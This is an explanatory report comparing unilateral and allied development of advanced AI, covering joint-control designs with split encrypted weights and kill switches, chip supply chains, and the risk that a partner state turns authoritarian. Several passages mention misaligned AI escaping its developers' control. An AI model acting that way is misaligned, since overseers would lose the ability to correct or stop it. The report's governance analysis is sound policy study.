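# Building Advanced AI with Allies or Alone, and the Risk That a Partner Turns Authoritarian

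## What allied and unilateral AI development mean

A few companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), using chips that depend on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. As these systems grow more powerful, people disagree about which governments should be involved in developing them. In *unilateral development*, one state builds and controls the most capable AI, through its government or its companies, and gives other states no say. In *allied development*, several friendly governments share in the work through supplies and access, joint control, or both. People who discuss unilateral development nearly always have the United States in mind. Its most likely partners are the *middle powers*, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and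 South Korea.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens if a government turns authoritarian. Suppose the United States builds AI far ahead of anyone else's, and some years later a president starts ignoring court rulings and then ensures they cannot lose an election. Sharing the technology with allies might help protect Canadians, Germans and Americans from that government, because the allies might be able to withhold their cooperation. But each ally with access is also one more government that could turn authoritarian.

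### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability so far. Training one produces its *model weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. *Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. In a political crisis, a thief can copy the weights, and nobody can undo the theft. A data centre stays where it is, but the host government can send soldiers into it.

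*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets a higher bar than some writers in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where AGI must also work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each chose their own definition, but most had in mind a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

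*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told US federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", a name that covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some agencies still use the old name (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean any AI, while researchers who write about national or joint projects mean the hypothetical kind defined above.

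An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities jump within months or a few years. Forethought imagines algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within one year. A lead of a few months at the start could be enormous by the end, perhaps large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. Such a lead is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists what the holder might do, including raising an army very quickly, disarming other militaries without bloodshed and sabotaging rival AI projects. Forethought calls this speculative.

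The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would give anyone such power over a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming first strike would have to succeed without any real-world test, against an opponent who can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep its systems off the network. This is a serious objection, but it is less reassuring for countries without their own nuclear weapons. Britain and France have them, but Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American ones, so they would depend for protection on the government they had come to fear.

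An *authoritarian turn* happens when a state that was democratic when an arrangement began stops being a democracy. This can happen in a day through a coup, or slowly through *democratic backsliding*, in which people in office weaken elections, courts, the press and the legislature. Backsliding makes treaties harder to draft, because there may be no moment when the partners can agree that a state is no longer democratic.

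### Four arrangements

Plans to build advanced AI differ in who holds the weights, who hosts the compute and who has a veto. They range from one country building alone, to a coalition that shares supplies and access, to a single project under joint control. Middle powers could also build without the United States.

When one country builds advanced AI alone, its companies or government keep the weights, most of the compute is on its soil, and no foreign government has a veto. The United States is fairly close to this now, with companies leading. The research group Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June on an executive order that lets the US government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

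That balance between companies and government could shift quickly. Forethought points out that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, and can watch what the company does and take it over once the stakes are clear. A state project would then need its own checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a separate team to estimate catastrophic risks, and advance plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs. These precautions are sensible, but everyone carrying them out would work for the state whose democracy was in doubt.

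A coalition can share chips, rules and access to models while the leading country keeps the model weights. Allies buy chips, pay to use models over the internet, perhaps host some data centres, and agree on common rules on, for example, what to sell to China. Parts of this already exist. *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes an order that promotes exports of American AI technology. The leader can cut off an ally's access to a model overnight. The allies have no vote on what the models do, but they can refuse to sell chip-making machines or memory, which hurts the leader's next data centres but leaves the existing ones running.

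Joint control goes further, because no single government can train, change or deploy the AI without the consent of others. Forethought has worked out a detailed version modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites, though it expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. If the engineering allows, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and permit decryption only when two-thirds of the founders agree. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would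 have access to *kill switches*, which let a partner disable a data centre, including one in another country.

The voting rules are less equal than this may suggest. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, since most need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing weights or changing the basic aims that developers train into the AI, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these alone, because the other members together have only 48% of the votes. Its partners could also block one if four of the eight refused, since at most five founders would then be in favour and the rule requires six. How much the United States could decide alone would therefore depend on which decisions count as major.

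Middle powers might prefer to build frontier models without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), proposes such a project. The members would hold the weights, and the founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The compute would sit in member countries as far as possible. The plan relies on the German supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 graphics chips, and on five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The United States would have no vote, but it would still have leverage because the project depends on members being able to keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. The members would also gain no say over what the United States builds for itself.

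### Who has the compute and who makes the chips

The effect of a refusal depends on who owns and makes the hardware. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters as of May 2025. A newer count from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11%, based on Epoch's separate data on chip ownership. Its 5% figure for Europe is an assumption about 2031.

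The 15% and 10% figures measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't show that China has lost ground. The older figure covers only clusters that Epoch could identify. In October 2025 these came to 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined, whereas Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI, puts the world total at 17.1 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster numbers as lower bounds, and the true total is evidently much higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's stock. That implies a stock of about two million, which is nearly nine times what the cluster data show and about 12% of Stanford's world total, close to the newer shares.

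The American lead is very large on either count, but it may not last. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so recent purchases soon make up most of the total. A determined group of buyers could therefore raise its share within a few years. China will struggle to do so with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

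The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, most of them friendly. American firms design most of the leading chips, but they rely largely on allies and Taiwan to turn those designs into working products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that supply is already tight, with spending on AI chips climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the table, the fabrication entry is based on Stanford HAI and the packaging entry on Epoch AI. The others come from *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned chart, so their percentages are rough.

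| Step | Where | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography: machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Netherlands | ASML, the only maker |
| Materials and tools: silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings, factory equipment | Japan | Japanese firms supply about 55% of wafers and 70% of coatings; Tokyo Electron has about 15% of the equipment market |
| High-bandwidth memory: fast memory stacked beside the processor | South Korea | SK Hynix, with about 60% of the market, and Samsung, with about 22% |
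| Fabrication and packaging: making the processor and joining it to its memory | Taiwan | TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip and also packages many of them |

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be founders of the joint project that Forethought describes. Taiwan would not, although it could apply to join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to take part, even though Taiwan is home to the company that makes nearly all the chips.

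### Three ways a partner can fail

The danger from a bad partner covers at least three events, which call for different protection.

If the leading country turns authoritarian, its government will control any weights and compute within its reach. If that country built AI alone, other states will have little to bargain with except supplies. Forethought proposes split weights and kill switches to guard against this, for example if the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has reached AGI. Half of those data centres would be on American soil, so the switches would have to work even if the US government tried to disable them.

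A junior partner may turn authoritarian instead. What the new regime can do depends on what its allies have given the country. If it uses the model through an account, they can close the account, but they cannot take back a full copy of the weights. If it holds only one part of an encrypted set of weights, that part should be useless by itself. Even so, the regime would inherit its predecessor's vote, its access to the kill switches and whatever its engineers had learned, and it could try to demand large concessions in return for cooperating.

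Adding partners makes it less likely that every member of a coalition turns authoritarian, but more likely that at least one does. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher Will MacAskill of Forethought argued that any one democracy has "a reasonable chance" of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five are unlikely all to do so. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that all five turn is then 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does, leaving the coalition to deal with an authoritarian member, is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

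Assuming that each member's risk of turning authoritarian is independent makes the coalition look safer than it is, because democracies suffer the same recessions and their politicians copy one another. MacAskill also thinks that writing the AI's guiding principles together would lower the risk for every member. Each government would want the AI to refuse to help with a coup in any member country, so a leader who wanted to stage one would have less help.

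A partner can also let its allies down while remaining democratic. A new government may withdraw from a treaty that its predecessor signed, or reserve the best models for its own firms, with its voters' approval. Abecassis and colleagues describe how a supplier state could copy sensitive data that passes through its models, degrade the service or end it, all of which a democracy could do. A second supplier or a domestically built model protects fairly well against this kind of unreliability, but much less against a foreign autocrat who controls superintelligence. The warning signs also differ. A cancelled chip delivery is weak evidence that democracy is failing in the country that cancelled it, and a government that is dismantling its own courts may still honour all its contracts with allies.

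## The case for one country building alone

A country that builds advanced AI alone doesn't have to rely on a partner. People who favour this approach, most of whom have the United States in mind, argue that a single chain of command can act faster than a committee of governments, and that no ally can veto the country's decisions in a crisis. Fewer people have the chance to leak or steal the model's weights, and an ally that never received the technology can't misuse it if its government later turns authoritarian.

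That last argument is partly right. In the earlier illustration, a country building alone faces a 10% risk of turning authoritarian, while a coalition faces a 41% risk that at least one member will. But a junior member that turns may hold little of the system, whereas a sole builder's new rulers would hold all of it.

### What American officials have asked for

The best-known official proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. Congress would give the executive branch money and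 authority for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report and listed this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

Despite the name, companies would have done much of the work. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies. The same report also calls for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, but the coalition's purpose would be to align trade and investment policies against China rather than to build AI together.

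The Trump administration has adopted the language of this proposal more than its substance. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). That July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with a statement by Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), also invokes the Manhattan Project. But it sets up something much narrower, a Department of Energy platform where scientists can train AI on federal data and apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and critical materials. The order set no defined budget, according to Scientific American.

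Companies still build the frontier models, and the government asks little of them. A June 2026 order makes it policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and to protect American technology from theft (Federal Register, 2026). Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models instead of a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September the White House announced an accord with the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

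These policies treat allies mainly as customers. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* calls for exports to "allies and partners" and for turning the American lead into an "enduring global alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes this as a break with the Biden administration, whose proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power had angered allies. Selling AI to friendly countries may well improve relations, but it gives their governments no say in what American developers build, so the United States can do it and still develop advanced AI alone.

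The clearest official statement of undivided command is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a June memorandum. It describes a military chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. Agencies must make sure that no outside entity, "commercial or otherwise", can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This would stop a supplier from switching off a weapon in the middle of a battle. The rule would also cover a kill switch held by an ally, who could not use it without American approval.

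### Speed and command

Speed would matter most during an intelligence explosion. If the 100,000-fold gain in Forethought's scenario were spread evenly over the year, algorithms would become about 2.6 times more efficient each month, so a committee that took a month to agree could lose a lot of progress. A single government can also build fast channels for informing its own officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the example of CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Allies could build a similar channel, but they would still have to agree on how to respond to a warning.

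Joint control need not slow every decision. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could settle most questions alone, so the delays would fall on the major steps, where a pause may be worthwhile. Gibbons draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which an American president can launch on their own authority. This allows a very fast decision, but polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. A president may have only minutes to decide on a launch, while few decisions about training or releasing a model are likely to be that urgent.

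Nobody has run a joint project to build frontier AI, so evidence on whether working with partners causes delays must come from other fields, and it is mixed. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a fusion reactor in France, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of its main fuel experiments from 2035 to 2039. But the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser that the United States built alone, also opened years late, so some of ITER's delay probably comes from the engineering.

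Intelsat did much better. Governments founded it in 1964, and by 1969 it had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI more for commerce than for war. The United States dominated Intelsat in its early years, which may have helped the organization move quickly. But if the United States dominated an AI project in the same way, the other members would have less protection from it.

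Supporters of joint projects also reply that allies would bring money, talent and chips, which would speed up the work and widen the lead over China. This argument is weak for computing power at present, because the known clusters in the other G7 countries come to only about 7% of the American total, and pooling them would barely shorten a training run. The argument is much stronger for the supply chain. The United States can't soon replace Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese chip factories, so it needs their owners to keep selling whether or not it shares control, and a plan to build alone assumes that they will.

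### Secrecy

Every country that joins a project brings more staff and buildings for spies to target. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) raises this worry about a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its staff would come from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and would handle models that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. He thinks security could be daunting even for a coalition of allies. Spies in the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos included both Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American.

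Keeping foreigners out would not be enough to stop a determined state from stealing the model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to prevent this without government help. This is a good reason to involve a government, but an allied government could provide some of that help too. Splitting the encrypted weights among the partners would limit what a spy in one government could leak, but it would not stop engineers from passing on what they had learned about training the model.

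Secrecy also weakens oversight at home. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A president who hid an AGI project that well from foreign spies would also hide it from most of Congress, which would have no chance to object if the president misused it.

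### One national project or several

Most of these arguments about command and secrecy favour a single project under the state. The United States has several private developers instead, and Americans disagree about whether that should change. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the country can't leave such a dangerous technology to "oligarchs". Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

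The government might be able to create a single project without buying any company. The Defense Production Act lets a president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could use it to direct so much compute to a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

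In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. A single project would have no western competitor to race against, which should leave more time for safety. They expect the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulators could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

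The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute should speed up the work, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down later, once the systems became dangerous. But China could merge its own projects in response, or try to delay the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large bureaucracy might also innovate less. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause.

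A single project has fewer systems to defend and can use the government's best security. It is also a more tempting target, so attackers might strike earlier and try harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to protect model weights more against weaker thieves than against China. They think the government could protect several companies well enough, though they admit they aren't security experts. This may be optimistic, since a thief who wants any frontier model only has to break into the worst-defended company.

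Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one company, and no western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its founders could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or barring it from political lobbying. But Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop such a powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

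They are very unsure whether a merger would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad. They think how well the government runs or regulates the work matters more than how many projects there are. Their guess depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, at less than 10%, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% should worry more about having several developers, since each might build a system that escapes control.

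Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is inevitable, which some supporters give as a reason for the government to design one early. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. The government will want to be involved for national security reasons, but it can do that through contracts, as it does with weapons. So far it has taken this approach. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

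### Shareholders around the world

Under Bostrom's *open global investment model*, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares widely, including to foreign governments, pension funds and private investors. The host government, which is the United States in the main version, still sets the rules and can block unsafe products, but it promises not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. In one sketch, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and no country may hold more than perhaps 20% of the company. Bostrom sees this model as already partly in place, because foreigners can buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. He offers it tentatively, as a temporary arrangement for the years before superintelligence.

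Part of Bostrom's case is about fairness. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He compares this with world stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. A nationalised project scores about 0.96, even if every American has an equal stake, while world stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small and depends on a rough estimate of who owns the world's shares. Bostrom also hopes that rival states with a stake in the American company would race against it a little less hard.

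Shares alone would give foreigners little protection against an authoritarian turn. The company would still have to obey the government where it operates, and a president who ignores the courts can also ignore shareholders. Bostrom hopes that powerful Americans who own shares would resist a seizure. For stronger protection, he suggests that the company could keep some data centres and weights abroad. Its American data centres could also be built to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them a signed message. This would probably protect foreigners much better than voting rights, but it would give their governments a shared veto, which is the main feature of joint control.

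### Companies or allies as a check

One serious argument for building alone is that competing American companies would restrain an American president better than foreign governments could. The companies hold the model weights and employ people who can tell when someone has tampered with a model. They can go to court, and many of their staff can vote. A foreign government can do little in American courts and nothing in American elections, and its main threat, refusing to sell chips or machines, would take time to have an effect. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition forces companies to sell good systems to the public, whereas the leaders of a single project could drop a policy of doing so. Bostrom hopes for something like a dual veto, in which the company and the government can each restrain the other.

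A government with several AI suppliers needs only one of them to agree to an improper order. The June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, partly to end their dependence on a single one. That is sensible procurement, but if one of the eight companies refuses, the Pentagon can ask the other seven. Under Forethought's joint project, by contrast, a major decision fails if four of the eight American partners refuse. Although competition protects the public well against a company that wants to dominate, it offers much less protection against a president who wants help with something illegal.

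Competition may also not last, because once AI does most AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson would require that company to sell cheap access to models near the frontier, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Both rules would need a regulator strong enough to enforce them. Even with several companies, a few people make the decisions. Gibbons compares the chief executives who choose when to release a model to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons.

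The state could also take over the companies. Bostrom thinks AGI companies would be easier targets than defence contractors, which protect themselves by spreading factories and jobs across important political districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for mass unemployment. If the government seized the companies, it would control all their models at once and remove any check they had provided on its power.

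### If the builder turns authoritarian

The main weakness of building alone is that it depends on one country remaining a democracy. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who oppose a race by any country, argue that racing would itself help undermine democracy. If the United States turned authoritarian, people elsewhere would have no vote on what its AI did, no part of the weights and no kill switch. Their governments could do little except withhold supplies. Americans would have to restrain their own government, perhaps after AI had replaced many of the officials and soldiers who might have stopped it by refusing orders.

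Forethought attributes most of the gains from an international project to a monopoly on developing AGI and to limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A country building alone could also have a monopoly if it stayed far enough ahead. But the limits would have to come from its own courts, legislature, companies and voters, which an authoritarian government would already be trying to weaken.

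## The case for a coalition of democracies led by the United States

Supporters of a coalition of democracies want the United States to lead it rather than work alone. American developers depend on foreign suppliers continuing to sell to them, and a coalition would put that supply under an agreement. Members would also work together to keep chips from reaching China, adopt similar safety rules and defend one another. Supporters proposed the coalition mainly to stop existing autocracies from getting ahead, and at first they said little about the possibility of a member becoming an autocracy.

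### The free world and the "entente"

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition faced an Iraqi army of about the same size whose technology was 20 to 30 years older. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, because superintelligence could do decades of weapons research in a few years.

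Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety reasons. A two-year lead would let the democracies pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to safety research, while with only two months they would probably rush. He doubts that a treaty with China could remove the pressure to rush while the race is close. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating, but a state that cheated on an AI treaty might win outright within months. He would therefore have the democracies secure the lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

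This argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety, which competing American companies may be reluctant to do. It also relies heavily on American institutions. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could replace police and soldiers with obedient robots and never lose power. He expects that anyone would find such power hard to resist, which must include American presidents, but he offers no check on them beyond the hope that the country will follow "the wisdom of the Framers" of its constitution.

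Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", meaning a loose alliance. Democracies would scale up AI quickly, secure its supply chain and use it to gain military superiority. They would offer its benefits to every country that supported them, until their adversaries did better by joining than by competing. Amodei hoped that this might produce an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies permanently have the upper hand. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and calls it a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to escape everyone's control.

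In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Anders Corr (2025) supports the plan. He explains that China would receive advanced civilian AI only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan and other neighbours. AI would then help Chinese citizens get around censorship and press for democracy. Amodei was less sure that AI would favour democracy. Corr quotes him recalling that American policymakers had wrongly expected free trade to liberalise China. Attaching conditions to AI access is a sensible response to that failure, but it works only if the coalition is willing to withhold access even when China offers to pay.

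In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology had come true or were on course, but that his political proposals had done much worse. No coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls.

### A small circle for the most dangerous work

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a more cautious plan, in which the United States and its partners would find out the worst that enemies could do with advanced AI and prepare defences. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, were co-authors. The paper took no position on how close AGI was or whether governments should push to build it. It compared its proposal to a mountaineers' base camp, because governments would need these preparations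 whether or not they went on to build AGI.

The coalition would have three circles. In the smallest, a few governments would deliberately build dangerous models and test them, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. This circle would grow out of the American and British AI safety institutes, which had already begun testing unreleased models from three companies. The second circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, these are mainly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. The third would be a much wider scientific exchange that includes China. Zelikow and colleagues would let China join the second circle if it set up its own safety institute, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to cut off its supply of AI hardware.

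Supporters of a coalition argue that working with allies would help with recruitment, which the case for building alone tends to overlook. The best AI researchers come from many countries, and a project needs enough of them to believe that their work makes many countries safer, rather than advancing the interests of one. A purely American defence project might struggle to recruit them.

Membership of the inner circle would depend on being "ready, willing, and able". Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not get in automatically, even though they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that even members of the inner circle could lose their place. The United States and Britain worked closely on the atomic bomb, fell out over it and later repaired the relationship. President Eisenhower then moved towards sharing more with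 allies, and President Kennedy moved back towards sharing less. The United States was a democracy throughout, so an ally could lose access without any country turning authoritarian.

None of these membership tests covers the health of a country's democracy, and the plan has no procedure for removing a member. If a member of the inner circle became authoritarian, its new rulers would know which AI attacks work best and how well their former partners could defend against them. That knowledge couldn't be taken back, which is a good reason to keep the circle small.

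Zelikow and colleagues discuss one arrangement with a penalty. The leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that agreed to regulate AI at home, and could use export controls to enforce the bargain. They think the idea is worth considering but don't endorse it. The regulations would cover risks to public safety and global security, so a government could follow all of them and still use AI to track down its critics.

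### How Amodei's coalition would work

Amodei has since worked out the broader coalition in more detail. He has a financial interest in it, because Anthropic would benefit if governments kept chips from its Chinese competitors or bought more AI for defence. According to The Decoder, critics of his January 2026 essay accused the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Quartz wrote that the essay was also "a positioning statement". Amodei proposes some rules that would hurt Anthropic, including mandatory tests that could block its models, but his plan would not give allied governments a vote on what Anthropic builds.

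Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, makes the fullest case for a coalition. It proposes that members freely share chips and chip-making equipment and jointly deny both to adversaries. American export controls already restrict sales to China, but they work much better if the Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of their chip-making machines. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a coalition, since the United States can't stop those exports by itself.

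The resulting lead would be temporary. Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that chip controls could slow China for a few years, which democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He doubts that the delay could last longer, because China will eventually make enough good chips of its own. The plan therefore works best if powerful AI arrives soon, as he expects. If it takes 15 years, China may have caught up in chips by then, and the coalition would need another advantage.

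Members would also coordinate their safety rules. Under Amodei's proposed American rules, independent evaluators would test the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Compatible rules across members would lower companies' costs and leave careless developers fewer countries to move to.

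For a small country, the main attraction might be defence. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Members would jointly produce drones and cyberdefences, build secure data centres for classified work and share intelligence. They would also align their rules to approve new medicines faster, and help one another if AI caused mass unemployment. The coalition would start with democracies that already agree on most of this and later admit others that met its standards. As it grew, the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both increase. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join.

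Joining the coalition would not give allies joint control over the models. An ally with its own chips would be harder to cut off than one that only rents access to an American model, but it still couldn't stop an American company or the American government from training or deploying a system the ally considered dangerous.

### What happens when a member turns authoritarian

Amodei takes seriously the danger that a democracy could turn authoritarian. In the January essay, he ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Democratic governments normally can't turn their armies and intelligence services on their own people, partly because too many people would have to cooperate. AI tools need very few operators, so they could weaken that safeguard.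 Amodei adds that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

He would completely rule out a democracy using AI for mass surveillance of its own population or for mass propaganda. Existing law may not be enough to prevent these uses. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but wants close oversight so that a handful of people can't command a drone army by themselves.

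By June, Amodei had made these concerns a condition of membership, requiring coalition members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens. But members would also cooperate as sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Amodei doesn't say who would decide whether a member had broken the condition, or what would happen if it had.

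The two commitments can be reconciled, because a state can have full authority over its own affairs and still lose the benefits of membership. Similarly, a country can raise its tariffs and lose a trade deal as a result. On this reading, the other members would stop sending chips to a government that spied on its citizens, but they would never order it to stop spying. Export controls would be the natural penalty, since the coalition would already be using them against outsiders.

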